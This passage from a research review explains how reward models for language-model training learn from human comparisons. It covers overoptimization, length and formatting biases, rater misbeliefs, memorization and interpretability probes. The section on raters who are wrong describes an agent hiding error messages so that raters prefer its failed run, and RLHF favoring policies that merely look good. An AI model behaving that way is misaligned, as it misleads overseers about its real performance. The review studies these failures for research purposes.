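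A rater who judges by regret prefers asking a question to guessing, and the reward model learns to score asking 4 points higher. That is right as long as users reply. If a developer puts the assistant in an automated process where nobody can reply, guessing becomes better, but the reward model still scores asking higher. It learned which response was best when users replied, but did not separately learn what made that response best.

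Within the original setting, the mistake is often harmless, because choosing the action with the highest advantage is optimal. It can cause problems when an algorithm adds up learned advantages over many steps as if they were rewards. In small simulated grids, errors in the learned function sometimes meant that an agent scored higher by going in circles forever or ending a task too soon. Knox and colleagues used the direction of this bias to predict whether treating the function as a reward would help or hurt, and were right in 73 of the 75 runs where it made a difference.

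They also argue that regret makes better sense of how developers train chatbots. Developers usually optimize each reply as if it were a separate task, even though it belongs to a conversation. Treating replies separately is hard to justify if the score is a reward, but reasonable if it is an advantage that already accounts for the rest of the conversation. They don't claim that regret describes every human preference.

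### Raters who are wrong about what happened

In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People judged it from video and sometimes rewarded it for staying in front of the ball, which looked like a grasp. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, use this as an example of feedback that makes sense given what people believed but is wrong about what the AI did.

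Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, had already analyzed what such feedback teaches. In their main example, an AI agent tries to install software and fails. It can leave the error messages in the log or hide them. A rater who takes a clean log as a good sign prefers the run in which the agent hid the errors. Lang and colleagues prove that, when what raters see depends only on what happened, RLHF with unlimited comparisons favors the policy that looks best to raters. If that policy isn't actually the best, it makes its performance look better than it is, sacrifices performance to make a good impression, or does both. This can happen without any intention to deceive, and even when the reward model fits the raters' preferences perfectly.

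Lang and Forré propose correcting for raters' beliefs. They assume that people care about features of behavior and attach a value to each. A run's true worth depends on the features it has, but the rater's feedback depends on the features the rater *believes* it has. In the installation example, let working software be worth a and a clean log be worth b. If raters always take a clean log to mean that the software works, they rate every such run at a + b, and that sum doesn't determine a or b. This is the same problem as with correctness and length, except that here the two features go together only in the rater's mind.

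Now suppose raters also judge some runs in which they test the software themselves and find that it works despite a messy log. Those ratings equal a, so the developer can subtract a from a + b to find b. The developer can then give the run with the hidden error its real value, b, even though raters scored it a + b. More generally, Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the feature combinations raters believe they see are varied enough that every real combination can be built by adding and subtracting multiples of them.

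The calculation assumes that the developer knows which features people care about and what raters believe in each case. It also assumes that raters give exact numerical ratings, though Lang and Forré treat choices separately for a special case. They show that a richer set of features can sometimes replace the true set, and suggest using large pretrained models to supply it. Their results are theoretical, and nobody yet knows how well this approach would work in practice.

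### Why an accurate reward model can still fail

Developers commonly test a reward model on pairs they held back from training. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) describes three benchmark tasks in which learned rewards did well on such tests but led to poor policies, even with large amounts of preference data.

For example, suppose a prompt has 1,000 possible responses, all equally likely. A reward model ranks 999 of them perfectly but fails to detect a flaw in the worst response and gives that response the top score. Of the 499,500 possible pairs, the model misranks only the 999 that include the flawed response, so it ranks 99.8% of random pairs correctly. Suppose a developer then draws 1,000 responses at random, allowing repeats, and keeps the one with the highest score. The chance that the flawed response is drawn at least once,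 and therefore kept, is 1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

If the developer drew only 16 responses, the chance would be 1.6%. Choosing the best of n draws can make a response at most n times as likely, so a low error rate gives real protection only when n is small. The test would also be unlikely to expose the problem, because the flawed response affects one random pair in 500, while InstructGPT's contractors disagreed with each other on more than a quarter of comparisons.

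Reinforcement learning can fail in the same way. Suppose the flawed response scores 1 point above the others, which are nearly tied. The earlier formula for the best policy gives it a probability of about 0.3% when β is 1 and 96% when β is 0.1. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example with three responses. The worst starts with a probability of 2% and gets the highest reward, even though reward and quality are positively correlated across the model's ordinary output.

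Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Precise measurement would have taken a huge number of human labels, so they used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of people. They trained other reward models on its labels and optimized against those, both by reinforcement learning and by picking the best of n responses. The gold score rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gain followed the formula

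gain = d × (a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b depend on the reward model and its data. The formula implies that the whole gain disappears at e, or about 2.7, times the distance at which it peaks.

Later work found the same pattern elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula also fits methods such as DPO. Correcting for length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse, so length cannot be the only cause. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) finds overoptimization when a written rubric supplies the reward, so the problem is not limited to preference pairs. On medical questions unlike those used in training, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score being optimized kept rising to 72%.

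The most recent results concern how much more data would help. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified model that

gain ≤ s × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here s is the standard deviation of the true rewards, K is how far the policy may move in KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K is larger than the logarithm, increasing K further can't raise this limit. More comparisons do raise it, but very slowly. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by a little under 40%.

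Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and smaller reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. Across model sizes, noise levels and two optimization methods, a curve based on √(log M) explained about 95% to 99% of the variation in the best gain, while a straight line in M explained roughly half. The proof treats the true rewards of different responses as independent, which rules out shortcuts such as length, so a shortage of comparisons is enough to limit the gain even without misleading cues. Because the gold standard is itself a reward model, the experiments don't test whether human comparisons reflect anything people value.

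New comparisons can fix some of these errors if they use responses from the optimized policy. In the example with 1,000 responses, the optimized policy would give the flawed response 63% of the time, so annotators would see it almost immediately. If they can recognize the flaw, their comparisons could then correct the response's score.

### What richer feedback can fix

Asking people how strongly they prefer one response to another can supply information that comparisons omit. Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators how much they would pay to replace one response with another. In the example of A and B, the average amount for replacing A with B would be 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4, which equals the difference between the average values of 4.0 and 0.6. They prove that training finds the best available policy with enough data of this kind, assuming that money measures how much people value an improvement.

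Five annotators gave amounts for more than 25,000 pairs and reported that each pair took 6% to 10% longer than a plain comparison. In one experiment, annotators chose between two simple models that differed on only three prompts. A version of DPO trained on the amounts picked the model they preferred in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO. In a full training run, the two methods agreed with annotators about equally often on new pairs, 51.6% and 51.1%. When pairs were weighted by amount, the new method led, 56.7% to 52.8%. The amounts seem to have helped mainly by steering training toward the pairs that mattered more.

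Annotators didn't actually pay the amounts they named, and people with more money may name larger amounts for everything. To make annotators comparable, Whitfill and Slocum propose dividing each person's amounts by the standard deviation of that person's answers. If the 40% who prefer B would pay ten times as much as the others for *any* improvement, this step would turn their 10 into a 1, and A would win again. We can't tell from the amounts alone whether these people care more or are richer.

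Payments also would not separate correctness from length if the two always went together, because people would pay more for the long, correct answer. Separating them requires pairs in which the shorter answer is correct and the longer one is wrong. A rater who wrongly believes that the software works would pay for it despite the hidden error, so the remedy is a better-informed rater or a model of the rater's beliefs.

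People's behavior, whether a comparison, a payment or a demonstration, depends on what they value and also on what they believe and how they decide. Lang and colleagues cite a result by Sören Mindermann and Stuart Armstrong that nobody can learn both a person's values and their way of deciding from behavior without further assumptions. For example, a patient who mistakes a doctor's confidence for competence makes the same choices as one who likes confidence for its own sake.

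*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) shows that if two explanations predict exactly the same observations but call for different actions, any method based on those observations will be wrong at least half the time under one of them. More observations of the same kind don't change this. A reliable statement from the patient would help, and so would an intervention, such as showing the patient how each doctor's past cases turned out and seeing whether the choice changes. Good reasons to rule out one explanation in advance would also help. Pretraining might supply such reasons by making concern for competence the more natural explanation, but the patient's choices alone could not confirm that this explanation was right.

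## How far length, format and style explain reward scores

Length is a good surface feature to start with because anyone can measure it exactly. By 2020 researchers had noticed that language models write longer answers after RLHF, but most attributed this to the reinforcement learning algorithm. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) traced much of the increase to the reward models.

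### Length in early reward models

Singhal and colleagues used three preference datasets. In WebGPT, people compared answers to general questions. In Stack, the preferred answer was the one with more upvotes on a technical forum. In RLCD, a language model wrote both responses and was prompted to make one of them worse, for example by being unhelpful. They trained a reward model on each dataset and used PPO to optimize a 7-billion-parameter policy against it.

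| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response was chosen | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Share of the policy's reward gain that remains at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate after training on the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

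The longer response won only 56% to 63% of pairs, yet length and reward were strongly correlated among answers to the same prompt. The high correlation shows that little besides length affected the scores. It doesn't show how much weight length had, because a reward model that gave length a tiny weight and ignored everything else would also have a correlation close to 1. The correlation therefore doesn't by itself show that reward models amplify a mild imbalance in the data, which is how researchers often describe this result. On WebGPT, always picking the longer answer is right 55.7% of the time, and the trained reward model did only about six percentage points better.

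The policies then gained reward by writing longer answers. On WebGPT, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens. When Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length from before and after training, 98% of the gain in reward disappeared. More of the gain remained on Stack, where answers were already close to the maximum length.

For the last row of the table, the team replaced the reward model with a formula that gives higher scores to answers closer to a target length. On WebGPT the target was 156 tokens, so an answer of 156 tokens scores 1 and an answer of 78 tokens scores 0.5. Policies trained with this formula beat the model they started from about as often as policies trained with real reward models did.

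OpenAI models judged these contests in place of humans, and they may favor long answers. But length alone doesn't explain their choices. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time, while answers from the policy trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for moving away from the reference model made the difference, because it discourages padding and repetition, so the policy writes more by describing things more fully. This fits the selection view, since the starting model could evidently already write better answers and a very crude reward was enough to make it produce them.

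Discarding preference pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often had mixed results. On Stack, this removed the correlation between reward and length and lowered the reward model's accuracy to 61.9%. The policy trained with the new reward model gave much shorter answers, which beat the old policy's 57% of the time. On WebGPT, accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, though the reward model was also trained on fewer pairs. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

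These were small models trained on noisy data. Developers have since built much larger and more carefully chosen preference datasets, and researchers have moved from measuring correlations to rewriting responses so that only the style changes.

### Pairs in which style misleads

A correlation can't show whether a response scored well because it was long or because long responses tended to contain better content. To separate these explanations, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) built *RM-Bench*, a benchmark of 1,327 prompts about facts, code, mathematics and safety, each with a right and a wrong answer. For the factual prompts, they had GPT-4o write a correct answer and then a version with an error, and people checked both. For code and mathematics, they sampled GPT-4o repeatedly and kept one correct and one incorrect solution. For safety, a refusal is the right answer to harmful prompts and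 the wrong answer to prompts that only sound alarming, such as a question about how to kill an enemy in a video game.

GPT-4o then produced each answer in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing each version of the right answer with each version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The right answer has the richer style in three of them (labelled "easy"), the styles match in three ("normal"), and the wrong answer has the richer style in three ("hard").

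In one of the paper's examples, a reward model gave 4.48 to a sentence that correctly said Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition". A longer version of the wrong sentence scored 4.66. If a reference model wrote the correct sentence and the long wrong one equally often, the best policy at β = 0.1 would write the long wrong one about six times as often as the correct one.

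Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models in 2024, and even state-of-the-art models averaged 46.6% accuracy on hard pairs, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Wang, Donoway and Murfet provide a more recent baseline in *Patterning in Practice* (September 2026). They trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B on about 75,000 pairs from Skywork-Reward-Preference, a popular public dataset. The table shows the model's average accuracy over five training runs.

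| Type of prompt | Style favors the right answer | Styles match | Style favors the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 90.5% | 73.2% | 29.9% |
| Code | 73.0% | 52.2% | 29.1% |
| Mathematics | 88.7% | 60.6% | 21.4% |
| Harmful requests | 99.1% | 98.6% | 96.9% |
| Harmless requests that sound alarming | 96.3% | 92.2% | 74.9% |
| Overall | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |

A reward model that used only style would score 100%, 50% and 0% in these columns, and one that used only substance would get the same score in all three. This model falls in between. It scores 70.6% when style can't help, so it can often recognize the better answer from substance alone. The 87.6% overstates this ability because 17 points of it come from style. When style and substance conflict, the model scores 42.4%, which means it is wrong more often than right.

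If we assume that a richer style never lowers a response's score, we can estimate how many comparisons style decides. The model gets roughly 42% of comparisons right even when the worse response has the richer style, and about 12% wrong even when the better response has it. In the remaining 45%, the model gives the higher score to whichever response has the richer style.

The overall figures combine types of prompt with very different results. On harmful requests, style hardly matters. On harmless requests that sound alarming, where refusing is wrong, the reward model is right 92.2% of the time when styles match. A model that simply rewarded phrases such as "I can't help with that" would do badly on these requests, so the reward model's score must depend on how the response relates to the prompt. This is closer to what we would expect from a model that had learned a value.

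In code, by contrast, the model's accuracy is close to chance when styles match, and style changes it by 44 points. The detailed, formatted solutions are only about a third longer than the short ones, so even a modest difference in style can have this effect. As in the earlier logistic regression examples, a model with no better feature to use would be expected to rely on style. The code results don't show that the same model is unable to tell a dangerous answer from a safe one.

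The two answers in a hard pair also differ in more than style. The short factual answers average 40 tokens, and the formatted wrong answers average 489. A long answer with one error may contain much correct information that the short answer omits, and a reasonable person could sometimes find it more useful. Preferring it still counts as a mistake in RM-Bench, where the standard is correctness. Comparisons between plain and formatted versions of detailed answers are cleaner tests, because the rewriting was supposed to keep the content the same.

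### When people like the same features

To call a preference for some feature a bias, one needs to know what people think of that feature. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested this for five features: length, list structure, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. They had GPT-4o rewrite responses to exaggerate one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Rewriting can introduce other changes, so they had GPT-4o undo the exaggeration in a second rewrite and compared the two rewrites. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided. The four reward models in the study were trained on the same Skywork data as the Gemma model above.

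Across all five features, the reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, but the rate varied greatly by feature. People usually preferred responses with a list, so although the reward models scored the list version higher 89.5% of the time, their choices conflicted with people's on only about 15% of these pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they conflicted more than half the time. For instance, the reward models gave higher scores to a response that made many general claims, where people wanted a few specific ones.

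Annotators also preferred lists in the training data, choosing the response with a list 65.5% of the time when only one response in the pair had one. Part of the increase from 65.5% to 89.5% comes from how the two figures are calculated, rather than from the reward model amplifying this preference. A reward model that matched the annotators exactly would score a list about 0.64 higher than an otherwise identical response, since σ(0.64) is about 0.655. If nothing else differed, the list would then score higher in 100% of pairs, even though annotators would choose it in only 65.5% of them. Counting which response scores higher can therefore show which features affect a score, but not how much.

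A preference for jargon is harder to explain. Jargon was a weak cue in the training data, where annotators chose the response with more of it in 54.4% of the pairs that differed in jargon, and people shown the rewritten pairs tended to dislike it. Perhaps responses with technical terms were more often written by someone who knew the subject. If so, a reward model that used jargon as a stand-in for expertise would score a response too highly when someone added jargon without adding knowledge.

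Singhal and colleagues accept that length may be a legitimate thing to optimize, because a longer answer can be more informative. Someone who asks how to renew a passport probably wants the list of documents as well as the name of the office. Length and quality go together in that case, so removing every correlation with length would make the reward model worse. A reward model makes an error when extra length raises the score without the content that usually comes with it. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested for this by padding answers, and the models preferred the padded version 60.1% of the time.

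Further training on pairs in which the exaggerated response was marked as rejected reduced the reward models' disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, with little change in accuracy on RewardBench. The improvement was modest, even though the training directly targeted these biases.

### How training changes what a reward model rewards

Testing a finished reward model doesn't reveal whether preference training gave it a bias or failed to remove one. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) could compare a reward model before and after training on Anthropic's dataset of 160,800 comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, because OpenAssistant, an open-source project, had released both versions. Both had also been trained on question answering, summarization and instruction following.

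The team had GPT-4 Turbo label every response for 19 features. Two were intended (helpfulness and harmlessness) and 17 were not, including eloquence and positive tone. They then regressed the reward on these labels. The coefficient for a feature estimates how much higher a response scores with that feature than without it, when the prompt and the other features are the same.

Before training on Anthropic's data, harmless responses scored 0.85 lower than harmful ones. Afterward they scored 2.09 higher, on a scale from about −8.5 to 6.2. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Preference training therefore strengthened the intended feature and weakened a surface feature, which is evidence against the idea that it mainly teaches surface cues. However, harmlessness was unusually likely to be learned, because Anthropic's annotators had been asked about it and many of the pairs differed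 in it.

The later model still ranked 26% of the training pairs differently from the people who labeled them, including 8% that the earlier model had ranked as the labelers did. Some of these disagreements may come from mistakes in the human labels. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice in 34% of the pairs where both reward models disagreed with it, and in 86% of the pairs where both reward models agreed with it. But this doesn't show which ranking was right, since AI models may share biases that people don't have. GPT-4 Turbo also rated the two responses as no different in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of all pairs, so many were close calls.

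Revel and colleagues also had another model rewrite 1% of the data in a different tone while preserving the meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human choices fell from 74% to 71%. Positive tone was the only feature with a clear effect. When rewriting made the chosen response less positive or the rejected response more positive, the odds of a new mistake rose by 12% or 13%. The reward model was therefore somewhat sensitive to tone, but far less than the reward models on RM-Bench were to length and formatting.

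The study's two main weaknesses are that its reward models had only 435 million parameters and that some of the feature labels changed when a different AI model assigned them. A regression also can't separate harmlessness from a cue that always accompanies it but isn't among the 19 features.

### What reward models memorize

A reward model can rank a training pair correctly because it learned a general rule or because it memorized that pair. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) separated the two by training the same reward model on 25 subsets of the data, with each pair included in 20 subsets and left out of five. A pair's counterfactual memorization score is the average probability that models trained on the pair give to the annotator's choice, minus the average from models that weren't trained on it. If those averages are 0.90 and 0.60, the score is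 0.30.

The study used two datasets. In PRISM, about 1,400 people from 38 countries talked with 21 language models and rated the responses from 1 to 100, which yielded 57,900 pairs. The second was the English part of Community Alignment, the dataset from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. It contained 137,000 pairs from about 770 people in India and the United States, and a single language model wrote all the responses.

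Verhoeven and colleagues used automated tools to measure 84 features of each response to find out what made a pair easy or hard. The features covered length and complexity, emotion, politeness, the type of statement, sycophancy, whether the response complied with the request, and how human the model made itself sound. The team added information from the datasets, such as who the annotator was, how strongly that person preferred one response and, for PRISM, which language model wrote each response. They then trained a small neural network to predict the reward models' performance from all of this.

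| What the network predicted | Variance explained, PRISM | Variance explained, Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the annotator's choice, pair in training data | 56% | 63% |
| Probability of the annotator's choice, pair left out | 52% | 38% |
| Difference between the two (memorization) | 39% | 33% |

These figures measure how well one can predict whether the reward model will get a pair right, not the score it gives a response, so they don't show that surface features determine about half of the reward. Some of the most useful predictors, such as the strength of the annotator's preference, are not surface features. Some pairs would be easier than others even for an ideal reward model, and one could predict which.

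In PRISM, the most important predictor of the reward scores was which language model had written the response. The reward models never received this information, but they could apparently recognize the writing styles of the 21 language models, and they scored some models' responses higher. This was partly justified, because their ranking of the language models was close to the annotators' own. But they were relying on which model had written a response instead of on its merits, and they did much worse on pairs they hadn't trained on when the annotator preferred a response from a usually weaker model.

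Community Alignment has only one author, so this cue was unavailable. Information about annotators mattered more there, mainly because the reward models did badly on unseen pairs from people with at most a secondary education. The team found no difference in these people's English or in the topics they discussed. But nearly all of them had joined in a second round of recruitment, so the reward models may have memorized something about how that round was run.

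The reward models ranked pairs well, whether or not they had trained on them, when the chosen response did what the user asked and the rejected one did not. They did worse when annotators preferred a refusal, and in PRISM they relied more on memorization for responses with disclaimers and similar signs of reluctance. They also correctly ranked unseen pairs in which the chosen response was longer or more complex, but got many of the exceptions right only by memorizing them. In PRISM, the most heavily memorized pairs included some where the annotator had chosen a very brief response, sometimes a single word.

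The evidence on length isn't entirely consistent. In PRISM, length and complexity had the second-largest average influence on the network's predictions for unseen pairs, but these features alone explained practically none of the variance in performance. Length seems to matter in combination with other things, such as which model wrote the response. Sycophancy, one of the most commonly discussed faults of chatbots, contributed little in either dataset.

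The user margin, the paper's term for how strongly the annotator preferred one response, was the strongest predictor of performance on training pairs in Community Alignment and the second strongest in PRISM. It was a much weaker predictor for unseen pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models memorize the wrong pairs. Ideally, a model would handle clear cases with general rules and memorize the difficult exceptions, but these models seemed to memorize clear cases, where widening the gap between the scores safely reduced the logistic loss. In PRISM, though, the researchers had included the annotators' ratings in the training objective, which may account for part of the pattern there.

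The reward models had only 1 billion parameters, and the team trained added parameters equal to just 2% of that number. The models correctly ranked 63% of held-out pairs in PRISM and 69% in Community Alignment. Both figures were two or three points below their best because the team trained for three passes over the data to give memorization time to develop. A smaller experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model gave very similar results, but the largest reward models are much larger than that. The analysis also finds only associations, because nobody changed the style of a PRISM response to see whether its score changed.

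### Reweighting the training pairs

If a reward model learns its preference for style from its training data, changing the data should weaken that preference. Wang and colleagues did this with the Gemma reward model by giving some training pairs more influence and others less, without adding new pairs. They call the method patterning.

To choose the weights, they first had to estimate how each pair affects the model's behavior. They took the trained reward model and sampled 400 slightly altered versions of it that still fit the training data well. For every training pair, they then checked whether the versions with a higher loss on that pair also had a higher loss on, say, the hard pairs in RM-Bench. If so, giving the pair more weight should lower the loss on hard pairs. The measure is called a susceptibility:

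susceptibility = −Cov(loss on the benchmark pairs, loss on the training pair − average training loss)

The team aimed for higher loss on easy pairs and lower loss on normal and hard ones. They calculated the smallest change in the pairs' weights that should achieve this, scaled it up, and trained a new reward model on the reweighted data. For about 5% of pairs the calculated weight was negative, so they reversed the annotator's choice in the training data.

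| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 77.4% |
| Patterning with 3 targets | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 76.0% |
| Patterning with 15 targets | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 73.1% |
| Reweighting by length only (one run) | 46.3% | 66.7% | 72.0% | 64.6% |

With three targets, accuracy rose by 14.2 points on hard pairs and fell by 14.0 on easy pairs, while overall accuracy stayed about the same. The team intended the drop on easy pairs. If a reward model judges substance correctly about 70% of the time and stops using style, its accuracy on easy pairs has to fall toward 70% as its accuracy on hard pairs rises. In ordinary use, good answers are often longer and better formatted, so ignoring length and formatting could still lower accuracy. On RewardBench 2, accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

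On factual prompts, accuracy became almost identical whether style helped (65.5%) or misled (65.9%), but on code nothing changed, and the model still got only 29.4% of hard pairs right.

The worst side effect was on harmless requests that sound alarming, where accuracy on easy pairs fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. The team traced this largely to 2,112 training pairs in which annotators had rejected a short refusal in favor of a much longer answer. Patterning had reduced the weight of these pairs, or even reversed them, because they favor longer responses. But they also train the model not to refuse harmless requests, which is hard to separate from length because it necessarily involves preferring a longer response. When the team restored the pairs' original weights, about two-thirds of the lost accuracy returned and the improvement on hard pairs remained.

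A more detailed target, with separate goals for each type of prompt, avoided the collapse. It gained 10.2 points on hard pairs and lost only 5.6 on easy ones, but it also lost 4.3 points on RewardBench 2.

Wang and colleagues also tried a cruder method based on length alone, which gave less weight to pairs in which the chosen response was longer. The resulting reward model had the opposite bias. It got 72.0% of hard pairs right and 46.3% of easy ones, and scored 9.4 points lower on RewardBench 2 than an unmodified model from a comparable run. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the team set the crude method's strength to match patterning's and didn't search for a better setting. A weaker version might have struck a reasonable balance. Still, patterning's weights were only weakly correlated with differences in length (−0.23), so patterning evidently used other information about the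 pairs.

RM-Bench supplied both the target and the main test, so the gain on hard pairs is less impressive than a gain on a benchmark the method had never used. The team had also looked at RewardBench 2 when choosing settings. The weights also worked on other models, which is better evidence that they capture something real. Weights calculated for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model raised accuracy on hard pairs by 16.0 points in a smaller Gemma model and 13.6 in a larger one, but by only 2.8 in a Llama model. The same data apparently produces a somewhat different bias in a different base model, as it did with "love" and "freedom".

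### What remains when style is equal

None of these interventions made the reward model much better at judging substance. When styles matched, accuracy was 70.6% with the original data and between 66.7% and 71.2% after reweighting. Style explains much of how the Gemma model ranks responses that differ in style. The model can still judge content when styles match, but this ability is limited and varies from excellent for harmful requests to almost absent for code.

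Results from newer reward models show that the limit can change. Wang and colleagues reproduce RM-Bench results for the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, whose developers selected 26 million preference pairs from a pool of 40 million.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
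| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

The best of these scores only four points lower on hard pairs than on easy ones, though it has less than a third as many parameters as the older model in the first row. These models reduced reliance on style and also improved judgment, whereas patterning only reduced reliance on style.

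RM-Bench had been public since 2024, so developers could have chosen their data to address the biases it tests. High scores on it also don't rule out other biases. Wang and colleagues cite Fein and others (2026), who examined five reward models, including some from this series, and still found biases related to length, expressions of uncertainty, the position of an answer, sycophancy and the style of particular language models. Removing directions from the reward model's activations could reduce some of these biases.

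## What interpretability finds inside reward models

A reward model can score a safe answer above a dangerous one because it detects either the danger or the wording of a refusal. If every safe answer in a test is also a refusal, researchers can't tell from the scores which of these the model is using. Interpretability researchers therefore look at the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a score. They can find information about danger there fairly easily, but it is harder to show that the score depends on it.

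### What a probe can show

To build a probe for honesty, a researcher collects hidden states from honest and dishonest answers and looks for a direction, p, along which the two groups differ. The probe's score for a new answer is p · h, which measures how far the answer's hidden state, h, lies along p. If these scores separate new honest answers from new dishonest ones, the hidden states contain information about honesty.

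A reward model's score may ignore information that a probe can find in its hidden state. Suppose the final hidden state has only two numbers, one for honesty and one for length, and the last layer gives them weights of 0 and 0.5. An answer with the hidden state (2, 3) scores 0 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. A probe could read honesty perfectly from the first number, but changing that number would not change the score.

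This is a serious concern for language models, because they must represent many properties of text to predict it. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (2023), Marks, Abdullah and colleagues made an early attempt to find what preference training had taught a network. They examined policies, not reward models, and defined "learned feedback patterns" as patterns in a policy's activations that the training had produced and that improved the policy's performance. They trained small language models with DPO, either on Anthropic's comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness or on pairs in which the more toxic response was preferred. Their probes distinguished text that the training favored from text it disfavored with at least 99.8% accuracy. However, a language model needs to tell toxic text from polite text to predict either, so a probe might have done nearly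 as well before the preference training.

On another task, where the reward depended on how positive each word was, the team removed features that GPT-4 had labeled as relevant. The average reward of the policy's text fell from 2.07 to 1.96 in one model and from 1.95 to 1.69 in another, and stayed at 1.43 in the third. The probes on this task were much less accurate, so these small effects don't show that the near-perfect probes had found something irrelevant. The results still illustrate why researchers need to measure a feature's effect separately from how well they can detect it.

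### Removing a direction

The stronger test removes a direction from the hidden state and recomputes the score. If p has length one, the new hidden state is

h′ = h − (p · h) p

and the score changes by −(p · h)(w · p). In the example, removing honesty turns (2, 3) into (0, 3) and leaves the score at 1.5, while removing length gives (2, 0) and a score of 0.

The result depends on how well the direction isolates the property of interest. If the honest answers used to build it were also longer, the direction might be (0.8, 0.6). Removing it would then lower the score from 1.5 to 0.48, even though honesty has no weight in the score. The two groups of answers therefore have to differ as little as possible except in the property of interest.

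In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) applied this test to five reward models: three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older one built on the language model DeBERTa. For each bias, they wrote pairs of answers that differed in one feature. They averaged the final hidden states separately for the two sides of the pairs, subtracted one average from the other, and rescaled the difference to get a direction of length one. They call removing these directions mechanistic reward shaping.

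If a reward model's last layer is linear, removing the difference between two groups' average activations at that layer's input always makes their average scores equal on the examples used to compute that difference, whatever caused the gap. The more informative results are how well the removal works on new examples and what else it changes.

### Length, hedging and position

To test the effect of length, the team had a small Llama model solve grade-school math problems 100 times each. For each problem, they kept one correct and one incorrect solution of similar length, about 180 words. The same model then rewrote the correct solution to be more verbose, averaging 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one, before and after the team removed the length direction.

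| Reward model | Concise correct solution, before | Verbose correct solution, before | Concise, after | Verbose, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |

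The DeBERTa model fits the classification view almost perfectly. It could not tell right from wrong when the solutions were of similar length, and its 83.7% accuracy on verbose solutions disappeared when the length direction was removed. The four newer models could recognize correct solutions, but padding made them more likely to prefer a wrong one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to the models' developers, who selected training data to discourage verbosity and apparently overcorrected.

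The newer models seem to penalize verbosity mainly in answers that someone has deliberately padded. Across the varied responses in RewardBench 2, their scores correlated positively with length (0.27 to 0.47), though the longer responses may also have been better. When the reward models chose among 64 ordinary solutions to each math problem, length hardly affected the newer models' scores to begin with. Removing the direction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, and the whole gain came from the DeBERTa model.

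Hedging had a larger effect. The team put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before some answers to questions from four datasets. When only the correct answer had this hedge, accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points on average, and by 30.6 points in the worst case. After the team removed the hedging direction, each model's average penalty was between −3.6 and 1.8 points.

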